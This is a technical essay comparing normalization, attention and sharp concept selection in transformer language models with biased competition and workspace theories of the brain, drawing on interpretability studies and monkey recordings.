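Different mechanisms can produce the result the normalization equation describes. In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026), model networks learned to reproduce LayerNorm with two groups of inhibitory neurons, one that subtracts and one that divides. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* instead cites experimental evidence that the brain normalizes through recurrent amplification. A transformer computes the division directly, so a drop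 in a normalized activation is not evidence that a head or neuron suppressed it.

### A fixed budget at each position

Suppose the residual stream contains a "Rome" component of length 3 and, at a right angle to it, a component of length 4 that represents the language of the text. The whole vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. If we ignore the gains and a constant factor, RMSNorm divides the vector by this length, so the "Rome" component becomes 3/5 = 0.6.

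Now suppose an earlier layer writes more about the language, so the language component grows to 6. The vector's length rises to √(3² + 6²) ≈ 6.7, and the normalized "Rome" component falls to 0.45, even though the "Rome" component in the stream still has length 3. If a later layer erased the language component, the normalized "Rome" component would rise to 1.

The total is fixed because RMSNorm always gives its output the same overall size. Zhang and Sennrich describe the result as a point on a sphere. The learned gains stretch the sphere, but *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output then lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on those gains.

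Normalization comes closer to displacement than the suppressing heads do, because the two contents can be unrelated. But the loss is gradual. If 4 perpendicular contents have equal length, each has 0.5 of the length after normalization that it would have alone. With 25 contents the fraction is 0.2, and with 100 it is 0.1. Adding more contents never removes one entirely, and a later component with large input weights can still read a small value.

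### Why the effect reaches every later reader

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that normalization lets each component affect almost every later one. In GPT-2, LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before each attention layer, each MLP layer and the unembedding. If the language component grows in layer 5, all later heads and neurons that read "Rome" at that position receive less of it for as long as the stream's norm stays larger. Copy suppression in the second-to-last layer affects far fewer components because few come after it.

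A smaller input can also change which features a layer outputs. A neuron's bias is fixed, so it doesn't shrink with the input. A neuron that responds only to a "Rome" component above 0.5 would respond at 0.6 but not at 0.45, while a neuron with a threshold below 0.45 would respond at both. Most neurons in language models respond more smoothly, so they would usually weaken instead of switching off.

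Global access requires wide reach, but it also requires one content to gain access as another loses it. Normalization shrinks "Rome" and "Italy" by the same factor, so it can't by itself favour one over the other. It also depends on the task only through what other components have already written.

Baroni and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 needs this kind of competition. They replaced LayerNorm's varying divisor with a constant, one norm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. Removing all the norms at once damaged the models beyond repair. GPT-2 XL ended with an average loss of 2.505 on held-out text, compared with 2.480 for a copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its norms intact. GPT-2 can therefore predict text almost as well when one representation no longer automatically shrinks the others.

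The result doesn't quite rule out a fixed budget. During fine-tuning, the researchers penalized the models if the size of the stream just before the unembedding varied between positions. A model that has learned to keep its stream at a constant size may still have limited room in it, though the limit would now come from its own components. The measure also covers only the next word, as in the studies of self-repair.

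### Lower confidence or a different leader

A common divisor and a suppressing component affect the output differently. Suppose "Italy", "Rome" and "Spain" are the only words in the vocabulary and have logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits: 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| "Italy" lowered by 1.5: 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 0.186 |
| All logits halved: 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

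Lowering the logit of "Italy" by 1.5 doubles the probability of "Rome" and makes it the most likely word, although the logit of "Rome" hasn't changed. The probability of "Spain" doubles too. The ratio of "Rome" to "Spain" stays at *e*, about 2.7, because under softmax the ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits.

Halving all the logits produces the same three probabilities, but "Italy" still ranks first. The final norm halves the logits in this way when the residual stream doubles in length. As with the rescaling in self-repair, this changes the model's confidence but not the order of the words.

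LayerNorm's bias allows a small exception, because it adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division. Suppose the text contributes 4 to the logit for "Italy" and 3 to the logit for "Rome", and the bias adds 0.6 to "Rome". "Italy" leads by 4 to 3.6. If the stream doubles in length, the contributions from the text halve to 2 and 1.5, and "Rome" leads by 2.1 to 2. RMSNorm has no bias, so it can't reverse the order.

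### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP layer seem to specialize in changing this common divisor. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons, after the measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. These neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the relative scores of words. Training usually penalizes large weights, so the neurons probably have some other effect.

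The explanation lies in the unembedding, which maps about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively along those directions. They add length to the stream without adding to any word's score, so the final norm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. In the example above, if the stream has length 5, a neuron would have to add a perpendicular vector of length 8.7 to double the stream's length and halve the logits.

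To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, first letting the final norm respond and then holding its divisor fixed. They compared six entropy neurons with 100 random ones over 25,600 tokens. Fixing the divisor removed much of the entropy neurons' effect on the model's loss, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. They found entropy neurons in five model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where ablating them changed the entropy but rarely the top-ranked word.

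Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of ordinary text followed by the same 100 tokens. The model became very confident on the second pass, and several entropy neurons changed their activity. When the researchers stopped one of them, neuron 11.2378, from rising above its average on the first pass, the entropy fell by up to 70%, so this neuron had been limiting the model's confidence.

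The neuron responds to the heads that detect the repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues made three induction heads attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level on the first pass. Like copy suppression, this is negative feedback on a prediction from earlier layers. Copy suppression lowers one word's logit, whereas an entropy neuron reduces every word's lead over less likely words. This raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong.

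Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which regulate confidence without using the norm. These neurons adjust each word's logit according to how common the word is. This changes the differences between logits, so it can change which word has the highest logit.

Researchers who hold the final normalization divisor fixed when they calculate direct effects will miss what entropy neurons do and get distorted figures for other components. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the resulting error in attention heads' direct effects on the correct word's logit was about half the average size of those effects.

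Their models without LayerNorm provide a further test, since entropy neurons should have no effect when the divisor can't change. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium raised the loss, but it made no difference in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that the neurons' lack of effect is only part of the reason.

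Entropy neurons don't seem to explain how a chatbot's confidence changes with post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after post-training and found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, even though the models' confidence had changed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats these neurons as part of output calibration rather than part of how a model estimates its confidence while it answers.

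### When "winner-take-all" fits

Researchers often call this kind of competition "winner-take-all", a term Maass (2000) defines formally in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*. A hard winner-take-all gate outputs 1 for its largest input and 0 for the others. In the *k*-winner-take-all version, each of the *k* largest inputs gets a 1. In the soft version, each output is graded to reflect its input's rank.

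LayerNorm and RMSNorm keep every component of their input, so they are neither hard nor *k*-winner-take-all. Ren and colleagues list winner-take-all among the roles that neuroscientists have proposed for divisive normalization, which does approach it when the exponent *n* is large. Inputs of 10 and 8 get 61% and 39% of the total response if *n* is 2, but 99% and 1% if *n* is 20. RMSNorm can't sharpen competition in this way because its exponent is always 2.

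The output softmax is loosely a soft winner-take-all, since a higher logit always gets a higher probability. But the probabilities also depend on the gaps between logits. Logits of 2, 1.9 and 0 have the same ranking as 2, 1 and 0, but they give the top word a probability of 49% instead of 67%.

Only the last step, picking a word, produces a single winner. Always taking the highest-scoring word is hard winner-take-all, but sampling according to the probabilities is not, because it would pick "Rome" 24.5% of the time in the original example even though "Italy" scores higher. Some systems first discard all but the *k* highest-scoring words, which is *k*-winner-take-all, and then sample from those that remain. All of this happens after the last layer, when the components that compute the logits have already run for that token.

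Attention heads also apply softmax, and later components do use the result. If a head scores three earlier positions 8, 4 and 0, it gives the highest-scoring one 98% of its attention and copies almost nothing from the other two. This is close to hard winner-take-all. But each head runs its own softmax, so another head in the same layer can attend to one of those positions and copy what the first head left out.

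## Biased competition in the brain compared with inhibition in transformers

An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the positions it reads, so its output is a weighted average. Many neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys combine two stimuli in a similar way. Their response to the pair usually falls between their responses to each stimulus alone, and it moves towards their response to the attended stimulus. These recordings support the theory of biased competition, in which one content can lose influence to another without a workspace.

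### What the theory claims

A common view in the 1990s treated attention as a spotlight that moves rapidly across the visual field and enhances whatever it falls on. Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, argued instead that attention emerges from slow competition between objects, which the brain processes in parallel. Together with an extension by Duncan, Humphreys and Ward (1997), in *Competitive brain activity in visual attention*, the theory makes four claims that could be true or false separately:

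1. Objects compete for the responses of neurons, because those neurons can't carry full information about all of them.
2. The competition is strongest between objects in the same receptive field, the part of the visual field to which a neuron responds.
3. Both the stimuli themselves and the current task bias the competition.
4. An object that wins in one brain system tends to win in others. This is the integrated competition hypothesis.

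The first claim starts from an experiment in which people see a brief flash of letters and have to report only the black ones. They are much less likely to report a black N if two other black letters appear with it, but two white letters make little difference. Capacity is limited, and the relevant letters take up most of it.

Large receptive fields are one plausible source of the limit. Receptive fields grow from about 0.2 degrees across in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to 3 degrees in area V4 and 25 degrees in the last part of the pathway for recognising objects. A colour-sensitive neuron with a large field might respond equally to one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones, so each added object makes its response less informative about the others.

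Bright, moving or new objects have an advantage in the competition whatever the task. Desimone and Duncan propose that the task influences the competition through a description of the wanted object, held in working memory, which favours neurons tuned to that object.

### Two stimuli in one receptive field

In 1985, Moran and Desimone recorded from single neurons while monkeys attended to stimuli at one location and ignored stimuli at another. When both locations lay inside the receptive field of a neuron in V4 or the inferior temporal cortex, the response to the ignored stimulus fell sharply. In V4, attention had no effect when one of the locations was outside the field. Attention had no effect in V1 either, but receptive fields there were too small to hold both stimuli, so the experiment couldn't test whether two stimuli inside the same V1 field would produce the effect.

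Moran and Desimone wrote that the receptive field seemed almost to contract around the attended stimulus. Many researchers took this as support for the spotlight view, though Sereno (1990), in *Commentary on Moran and Desimone's 'spotlight in V4'*, considered the results ambiguous. Fallah, Stoner and Reynolds (2007), in *Stimulus-specific competitive selection in macaque extrastriate visual area V4*, pointed out that earlier studies in V4 showed the two stimuli in separate places, so choosing a stimulus also meant choosing a place.

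*Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4* (Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone, 1999) provides the most detailed measurements, comparing responses to single bars and to pairs. In the first experiment, a monkey only had to look at a central point. One V4 neuron fired 11.8 times a second for a vertical green bar, 4.5 times for a yellow one, and 5.3 times for the pair, so adding the yellow bar cut the response to the green one by more than half. The same neuron fired 17.8 times a second for a slanted green bar, and adding that bar to the vertical green one raised the response from 11.8 to 13.8.

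Across 18 neurons, the second bar significantly changed the response to 83 pairs. In 71 of them, it moved the response towards the one it produced alone. This rules out simple addition, in which a bar that excites the neuron even slightly could never lower its response.

The second experiment tested attention. Three monkeys watched for a diamond at one location and ignored diamonds elsewhere, while the researchers recorded from areas V2 and V4. They described the response to a pair as a weighted average:

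pair = *w* × (second bar alone) + (1 − *w*) × (first bar alone)

The table gives *w* over all the pairs they analysed, 346 in total from 124 neurons.

| Area | Attention outside the receptive field | Attention to the second bar | Attention to the first bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| V4 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

When attention was elsewhere, the two bars had about equal influence. Attending to one bar increased its influence, but the ignored bar still had between a quarter and a third of the weight. Among pairs with a statistically significant attention effect, the V4 weights were more extreme, at 0.83 and 0.21, but selecting those pairs favours large shifts. In roughly a quarter of all pairs, the second bar changed the response and attending to the first bar did not measurably reduce that change.

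Competition can extend beyond the receptive field. Desimone and Duncan discuss recordings by Motter (1993), who found that attention affected responses in V1, as well as V2 and V4, even with only one stimulus in the receptive field. Attending to the stimulus lowered the response almost as often as it raised it. Motter's displays contained many distractors, which may have increased the competition.

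### Why the response is an average

Consider a neuron that fires 50 times a second for one stimulus and 10 times for another. With equal weights, the pair gives

(50 + 10) / 2 = 30

If attention triples the weight of the first stimulus, the response rises:

(3 × 50 + 1 × 10) / 4 = 40

Tripling the weight of the second stimulus instead would lower the response to 20.

Reynolds and colleagues explain this with a small circuit in which each stimulus sends the neuron both excitation and inhibition. The response settles at

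response = *B* × *E* / (*E* + *I* + *A*)

where *B* is the neuron's maximum rate, *E* and *I* are the total excitation and inhibition, and *A* makes activity decay without input. Set *B* to 100 and ignore *A* for now. The first stimulus contributes 0.5 to *E* and 0.5 to *I*, which gives 50 spikes a second. The second contributes 0.1 and 0.9, which gives 10. Together they give 100 × 0.6 / 2 = 30.

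Attention multiplies both the excitation and the inhibition from the attended stimulus. Tripling the first stimulus's input gives 100 × 1.6 / 4 = 40, as before. In this circuit, the yellow bar could have so much influence while producing so few spikes because a stimulus's weight depends on its excitation and inhibition combined, while the response to it alone depends on the ratio between them.

With *A* at zero, attention would not change the response to a lone stimulus, because it would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction equally. With *A* at 0.2, the value in the published simulations, tripling the input raises the response to the first stimulus alone from 42 to 47. Attention therefore matters most when there is a competitor, as the theory predicts. The simulated weights also changed by about as much as the recorded ones, but Reynolds and colleagues had fitted the strength of attention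 to the data. They don't claim that the brain uses this circuit.

*The Normalization Model of Attention* (Reynolds and Heeger, 2009) obtains the behaviour of biased competition from divisive normalization. The model multiplies the input by an attention factor before the division, so attention increases both a neuron's own input and the suppression that neuron causes in others.

One of their examples is a neuron that responds to upward but not downward motion, with both in its receptive field. Only the upward motion drives the neuron, but both enter the pool that divides its response. Suppose that the neuron fires 50 times a second for upward motion alone, that each motion adds 1 to the pool, and that the constant in the divisor is negligible:

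- With no attention to either, the response is 50 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 25.
- If attention triples the upward input, it is 50 × 3 / (3 + 1) = 37.5.
- If attention triples the downward input, it is 50 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 12.5.

These are weighted averages of 50 and 0. The unattended motion loses influence because it shares a divisor with the attended one, so no component has to detect the winner and suppress the loser.

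The model also accounts for experimental results that seemed to support different theories. In some experiments, attention multiplied a neuron's responses by a fixed factor, while in others it acted like an increase in the stimulus's contrast. The same equation can produce either result, depending on the size of the stimulus and how widely attention spreads. Reynolds and Heeger use the model to describe the computation and leave its biological mechanism open.

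### How one object wins in several brain systems

The pair experiments concern one neuron at a time. The integrated competition hypothesis adds that the systems for colour, shape, location and movement tend to settle on the same object. Duncan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is shown a red O on the left and a green X on the right. Separate modules represent colour, shape and location, and others represent combinations such as "red O". If "red" wins in the colour module, it supports "red O", which supports "O" in the shape module, and the win spreads in this way to the object's other properties.

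Some of the evidence that competition is integrated across brain systems comes from patients with brain damage. Patients with damage on one side of the brain may notice a single object on the opposite side of space but miss it when another object appears on the unaffected side. Damage to many different areas can cause this, as one would expect if a disadvantage in any one system spreads to the others. Treatments as different as moving the left hand and covering one eye can also reduce neglect of the left side. However, the integration is incomplete. Some patients neglect one side in only one sense, and in one study of healthy people, irrelevant sounds drew visual attention to their side but irrelevant sights didn't do the same for hearing.

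This account overlaps with workspace theory, since the winning object becomes available to many systems while the others lose influence. But Duncan and colleagues suggest that no single brain system need be responsible for attention. If so, an object can win in many systems without entering a common store, and evidence that one object wins across systems isn't enough to establish a workspace.

### What carries over to transformers

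Positions compete to influence an attention head's output, which is an exact weighted average of their contents. If a head splits its attention equally between two positions that would separately move a feature to 50 and 10, its output moves the feature to 30. Adding 1.1 to the first position's attention score roughly triples its weight relative to the second, because *e*^1.1 is about 3, and the result rises to about 40.

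The residual stream works differently, because contributions to it add. Two contents that separately give 50 and 10 along some direction give 60 together. Normalization then reduces the total, but not to an average. The table is for two contents of equal length, at right angles, with nothing else in the stream, except that in the middle column the first content's weight or length is tripled.

| Rule | 50 and 10 | 50 and 10, first tripled | 40 and 40 |
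|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Sum in the residual stream | 60 | 160 | 80 |
| Sum after RMSNorm | 42 | 51 | 57 |

After RMSNorm, adding the weaker content lowers the response from 50 to 42, which looks like competition. The last column distinguishes this from averaging, because two contents that each give 40 would leave an averaging neuron at 40 but raise the normalized sum to 57. The more unrelated content the stream already holds, the less adding more changes the divisor, and the closer the result comes to plain addition.

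**Sharing a receptive field.** An attention head can read any earlier position, so distance in the text doesn't limit competition the way distance on the retina does in the visual system. Two representations compete as if they shared a receptive field when the same head reads both, or when they share a position and are therefore divided by the same normalization factor.

Suppressing heads such as L10H7 fit biased competition poorly. In the monkeys, the second bar causes the suppression, and removing the bar ends it. L10H7 would lower the score for "love" even if "war" had no support. It also suppresses the leading candidate, whereas a task cue strengthens the relevant one.

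The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small are a better match, because they bias the competition between "John" and "Mary" for the name movers' attention. The bias comes from the repetition of "John", not from an instruction. Vision has a rough counterpart in the many neurons of the inferior temporal cortex that respond less to a stimulus the monkey has just seen. Desimone and Duncan think this gives new objects an advantage.

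Instructions can bias representations too, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "orange" while copying an unrelated sentence. For this to be biased competition, the instruction would also have to weaken the representation of other content that it didn't favour, which the appearance of "orange" alone doesn't show.

Some architectures build inhibition into attention. In the 2024 Differential Transformer, each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first. If the first set gives "Mary" 0.5 and "John" 0.4, the second gives them 0.1 and 0.6, and the multiple is 0.5, the resulting weights are 0.45 and 0.10, so the head reads far less of "John". A weight can also become negative. The head then writes the opposite of what it read from that token, and its output can fall outside the range of any weighted average of the values it reads.

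The analogy is weakest when it comes to one candidate winning across systems. Each attention head has its own softmax, so different heads can favour different contents. In Gemma, the features for the two readings of a garden path sentence shaped the continuation but barely affected the answer to a later question. Brains may also coordinate their systems through feedback. Duncan and colleagues describe how an object that wins in the inferior temporal cortex could strengthen its own features in V4, an earlier area. Later layers of a transformer can't change earlier ones at the same position.

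### Measuring a feature's response to a pair

The 1999 experiment could be repeated with a language model feature that responds strongly to "violin" and weakly to "map". The test text could be "The drawer held a violin and a map. The label read 7." One control text would replace "violin" with a neutral word, and another would replace "map". The researcher would measure the feature's activation at the final position of each text rather than at "violin", where the later word "map" can't affect it.

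An instruction before the text would replace the monkey's cue. "Remember the first object" and "Remember the second object" each direct the model to one of the objects, and "Remember the number" directs it to neither. None of the instructions names a violin or a map, because the name itself could activate the feature. The researcher should also run each instruction with two neutral words, to measure the instruction's own effect on the feature, and repeat everything with the objects in the opposite order.

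As in the monkey experiments, the researcher would fit a weight *w* over many pairs of objects. Pairs in which each object alone produces the same response are especially useful, since averaging leaves the response unchanged and addition raises it. If the model averages and the instruction biases the competition, *w* should fall when the instruction favours the first object and rise when it favours the second.

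Some sparse autoencoders allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. When one is used to measure competition, one feature could displace another in the autoencoder even if both remained in the model. Reading a fixed direction in the residual stream avoids this problem.

If *w* shifts, the researcher can repeat the cued runs with every attention weight fixed at its value under "Remember the number". If the shift disappears, it must come from heads reading different positions, as the name movers do under S-inhibition. If it remains, the instruction must also be changing what the model writes about the objects. In that case, fixing the normalization divisors as well would show how much of the loser's decline comes from sharing a divisor with the winner.

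## Sharp selection between two mixed concepts

The researchers who introduced the J-lens blended two words into a single token and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's early layers represented the blend, but its later layers mostly represented one word or the other. This resembles ignition, the all-or-none step by which a content gains access to the workspace in global neuronal workspace theory. In contrast, a neuron in visual area V4 usually responds to two bars at a level between its responses to each bar alone.

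### Blending two countries

The researchers replaced a country's embedding, the vector with which its name enters the network, with a weighted mixture of two. With France and Japan as an example,

mixed embedding = (1 − α) × "France" + α × "Japan"

At α = 0 the model receives an ordinary "France", and at α = 1 an ordinary "Japan". In between, it receives a mix of the two that doesn't correspond to any word. The researchers used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". For each combination, they raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at the mixed token in every layer.

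They then measured where the stream lay on the straight line between its two unmixed states, in the same sentence and layer. If *h* is the stream for the blend, and *h*F and *h*J are the streams for plain "France" and plain "Japan", then

share of "Japan" = (*h* − *h*F) · (*h*J − *h*F) / |*h*J − *h*F|²

The share is 0 for plain "France" and 1 for plain "Japan". In the early layers, it rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 onwards (layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth), it stayed near 0 or 1 for most blends and switched abruptly at some threshold. The J-lens measurements also put the start of the workspace layers at layer 38. The share is calculated without the J-lens, so the match is some evidence that the boundary is real.

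The share doesn't measure movement away from the line. If the two unmixed states are (0, 0) and (4, 0), a stream at (0.4, 5) has a share of 0.1, even though it is far from both. A share near 0 therefore doesn't prove that the model represents France.

At each layer, the researchers recorded the J-lens rank of whichever of the two countries ranked higher. In the very first layers, neither country ranked high. A few layers later, a country ranked high if it was unmixed, but not if it was part of an ambiguous blend. By layer 38, one of the two ranked high even for the most ambiguous blends, so the later layers seem to represent a recognisable country.

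### Transition width and two peaks

The researchers measured the sharpness by the transition width, which is how much α must change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. A share that equals α has a width of 0.8, and a perfect step has a width of 0.

They calculated the width both for the part of the stream along the two countries' J-lens vectors and for what remained after they removed the 16 strongest J-lens vectors at that position. Both widths were large in the early layers and fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. The width along the two countries' vectors was consistently somewhat smaller and reached its minimum earlier.

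Because an average can hide a split between sentences, the researchers also looked at individual sentences. For each pair of countries, they used the value of α at which the average response was most evenly balanced. In the early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, most of the J-space shares were near 0 or 1, while many of the shares for the rest of the stream were still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace layers, both distributions had two peaks, though the J-space peaks were more distinct.

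The two peaks add less evidence than they seem to, because a narrow transition produces them whenever the threshold varies between sentences. Suppose that "Japan" becomes dominant at α = 0.45 in one sentence and at 0.55 in another, and that α is 0.5 in both. If the share follows a logistic curve, the results depend on the width of the transition.

| Transition width | Share of "Japan", threshold 0.45 | Share of "Japan", threshold 0.55 |
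|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The J-space had the narrower transition, so its shares should split into two groups first. The peaks rule out one alternative, that in most sentences a blend leaves the later layers in an intermediate state.

### Similar boundaries in much smaller models

Other researchers have begun to repeat the J-lens work, but so far not the mixing experiment. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* repeated experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, covering what the model reports, how similar its layers are, and whether it can maintain a concept during another task. The layers fell into less distinct bands than in Claude. *JLence*, an unreviewed project run on a Mac, tested six other findings on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability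 research, shows J-space readings from a Qwen model, so outside researchers should be able to run the mixing experiment.

In a similar earlier study, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) mixed activations instead of embeddings. They ran two prompts, A and B, and saved the residual stream after the first layer at the last position of each. They then reran prompt A with a mixture of the two saved vectors at that position and measured how far the last layer's output moved from its normal value. They tested 50 mixtures per pair of prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

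One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". As the mixture moved from the first prompt to the second in the smallest Qwen2 model, the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. The balance between the two top predictions, "quiet" and "a", followed a similar curve. When the two prompts were similar to each other, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output moved almost in a straight line.

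Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches as stable regions, where small changes to the stream barely affect the output. They suggest that the two dissimilar prompts lie in different regions and the two similar ones in the same region. But the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. In models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion-parameter version.

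A steeper typical curve could mean that the model has more regions or sharper boundaries between them. To examine this, Janiak and colleagues took flat slices through the activation space of the larger OLMo, each passing through three real activations. They coloured each point by how closely its output matched the output of each real activation. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. With more training, patches of solid colour appeared and their borders sharpened, and in some slices a patch seemed to split in two. Both explanations may therefore be partly right. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

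Sharp selection is evidently common in trained transformers, including one with half a billion parameters. This weakens it as a sign of a workspace, unless such small models have a workspace too. *JLence* gives some reason to doubt that they do. It reproduced five of the six findings it tested, but not selectivity, the finding that changes to the J-space affect deliberate answers while leaving routine prediction alone. When it replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, the models identified a Spanish passage as French but also continued it in French. In Claude, the same kind of swap changed the answer but left the continuation in Spanish.

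If this holds up, small models have sharp selection without the separation between a workspace and automatic processing. But the comparison is loose, because *JLence* used a later generation of Qwen than Janiak and colleagues did, and a simpler way of identifying the J-space than the original paper did.

### From sharpness to ignition

A chain of mild steps can produce a sharp boundary without anything like ignition. Suppose that each layer turns a share *s* into

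new share = 3*s*² − 2*s*³

This curve is smooth, and each layer moves a share only a little towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A share of 0.40 becomes 0.35 after one layer, then 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and, after the fifth, 0.03. By symmetry, a share of 0.60 becomes 0.97 after five layers. No layer in this chain has a threshold for entry or makes the content available to any other process.

The straight lines in untrained models suggest that stacking nonlinear layers isn't enough to produce sharpening and that models learn it. They might learn it because a token in ordinary text names a single country, so it would help to treat an unclear vector as the nearest familiar one. When Janiak and colleagues inserted the mixture after layer 7 of a 28-layer Qwen2 model instead of after layer 1, the jump remained but was smoother, as expected if each skipped layer adds some sharpening.

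In Claude, too, the sharpening is spread over many layers, with the width falling over about a fifth of the model's depth. This gradual change fits the rival account, but it could also fit the ignition reading, because ignition in the brain takes time to build up and depth in a transformer may correspond to time in the brain.

The timing of the sharpening is hard to reconcile with the idea that entry to the workspace causes it. Sharpening is under way by about layer 21, well before the workspace supposedly starts at layer 38. The workspace may start earlier than the J-lens can detect, but then the sharpening would no longer match layer 38, and that match was part of the case for ignition. Alternatively, rival concepts may compete before entry, so that the later layers receive an almost settled result. Selection would then happen largely outside the workspace, as it might when mutual inhibition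 in the visual system selects between two pictures.

The part of the stream outside the J-space also becomes two-peaked, although it is supposed to carry mostly automatic processing. This is compatible with workspace theory, because Dehaene and Naccache point out that ignition in the brain also strengthens activity in the circuits that first extracted the content. The J-space sharpens first, so it could be driving the change elsewhere, but the same order would appear if both parts sharpened independently. The part outside the J-space may also keep more of the original mixed embedding, which would by itself widen the transition there, because that embedding changes in proportion to α and stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

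Removing both countries' J-lens directions from layer 21 onwards could separate these explanations. If the rest of the stream still settled on one country, the J-space would not be needed for the selection, but if it remained blended, the J-space would be doing more than reflecting a choice made elsewhere. The experiment would need a control that removes unrelated J-lens directions of the same size. A negative result would be hard to interpret because the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

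### Blends that never occur in text

No text contains a token that is 55% "France" and 45% "Japan", so no such vector appeared in the model's training. The model's response may therefore show how it handles damaged input rather than how it handles competing contents. The experiment can still be useful, since researchers have learned a good deal about competition in the visual system from binocular rivalry, which also depends on an artificial display. But ordinary ambiguity may not produce the same sharp choice. In smaller models, features for both readings of a garden path sentence were active together.

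Ordinary ambiguity can also add a third kind of content to the J-space. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* found that, in Qwen3.6-27B, Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean" ranked high on texts whose genre was unclear. After "the drummer boy kept the marching column in line" and a line break, these tokens appeared first, followed by "poem" and "song". The Chinese tokens largely disappeared when the text began with "A poem:".

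The researchers then pushed the stream away from these tokens' directions. The model normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after the push it often missed the joke and, in one case, listed the health benefits of eggs. Pushing along random directions had little or no effect, but removing the tokens' directions also had little effect, so the lens may capture the underlying representation only roughly. These prompts concern the genre of a whole text, which may well take longer to settle than the identity of one country. Still, they show that the J-space can represent the uncertainty itself, while the mixing experiment measures only which of two countries is ahead.

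### What is still missing

Dehaene and Naccache wrote the first draft of their commentary before the mixing experiment existed. Under the heading "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated", they wrote that the J-lens paper had shown limited capacity but not a competitive, all-or-none entry into the workspace. After the new analysis, they kept the heading but added that the early layers represent the ambiguity and that the J-space then quickly changes to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. They took this, together with a test of two simultaneous tasks, as a sign of limited capacity.

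The heading still seems right, because the mixing experiment tests which concept wins, not whether a concept enters at all. Every blend contains a country, and from layer 38 onwards some country always wins. In experiments on conscious access, by contrast, participants who don't see a faint stimulus usually see nothing. France and Japan also conflict in meaning, so a sharp choice between them is not evidence of limited capacity.

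This is why the test that Dehaene and Naccache call decisive varies the contrast of a single image and checks whether it suddenly appears in the J-space, so that the content is either present or absent and has no rival. They add that entry should depend on whether other contents already occupy the workspace. A fixed category boundary would not predict that, so a threshold that rises when the workspace is occupied would be better evidence for ignition than a steep curve alone.

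The same test is harder to run with text. Shrinking the embedding of "France" would not weaken the word the way low contrast weakens an image, because the normalization before the first layer largely restores the embedding's length. An image network may also undo part of a change in contrast, so the researcher should first confirm that its early layers respond less to lower-contrast images.

### Repeated trials without randomness

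Dehaene and Naccache's proposed test also requires repeated runs at the threshold. A person can respond differently to the same stimulus because brain activity fluctuates from moment to moment, but a transformer's input has to be varied. Choosing the next word at random doesn't help, because that happens after the layers have run.

In the mixing experiment, the same blend of two countries appeared in 40 sentences, each counted as a trial, so only the sentence varied between trials. If a sentence about holidays tips the blend towards Japan, it will do so every time. The two peaks therefore show that context can determine how an ambiguous input is interpreted, whereas in the human result, responses differed even when the input and context were the same.

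A closer equivalent would keep the sentence and the blend fixed and add a small random vector to the embedding in each run. With images, the researcher could add fresh visual noise to each copy. Each noisy copy would count as one trial.

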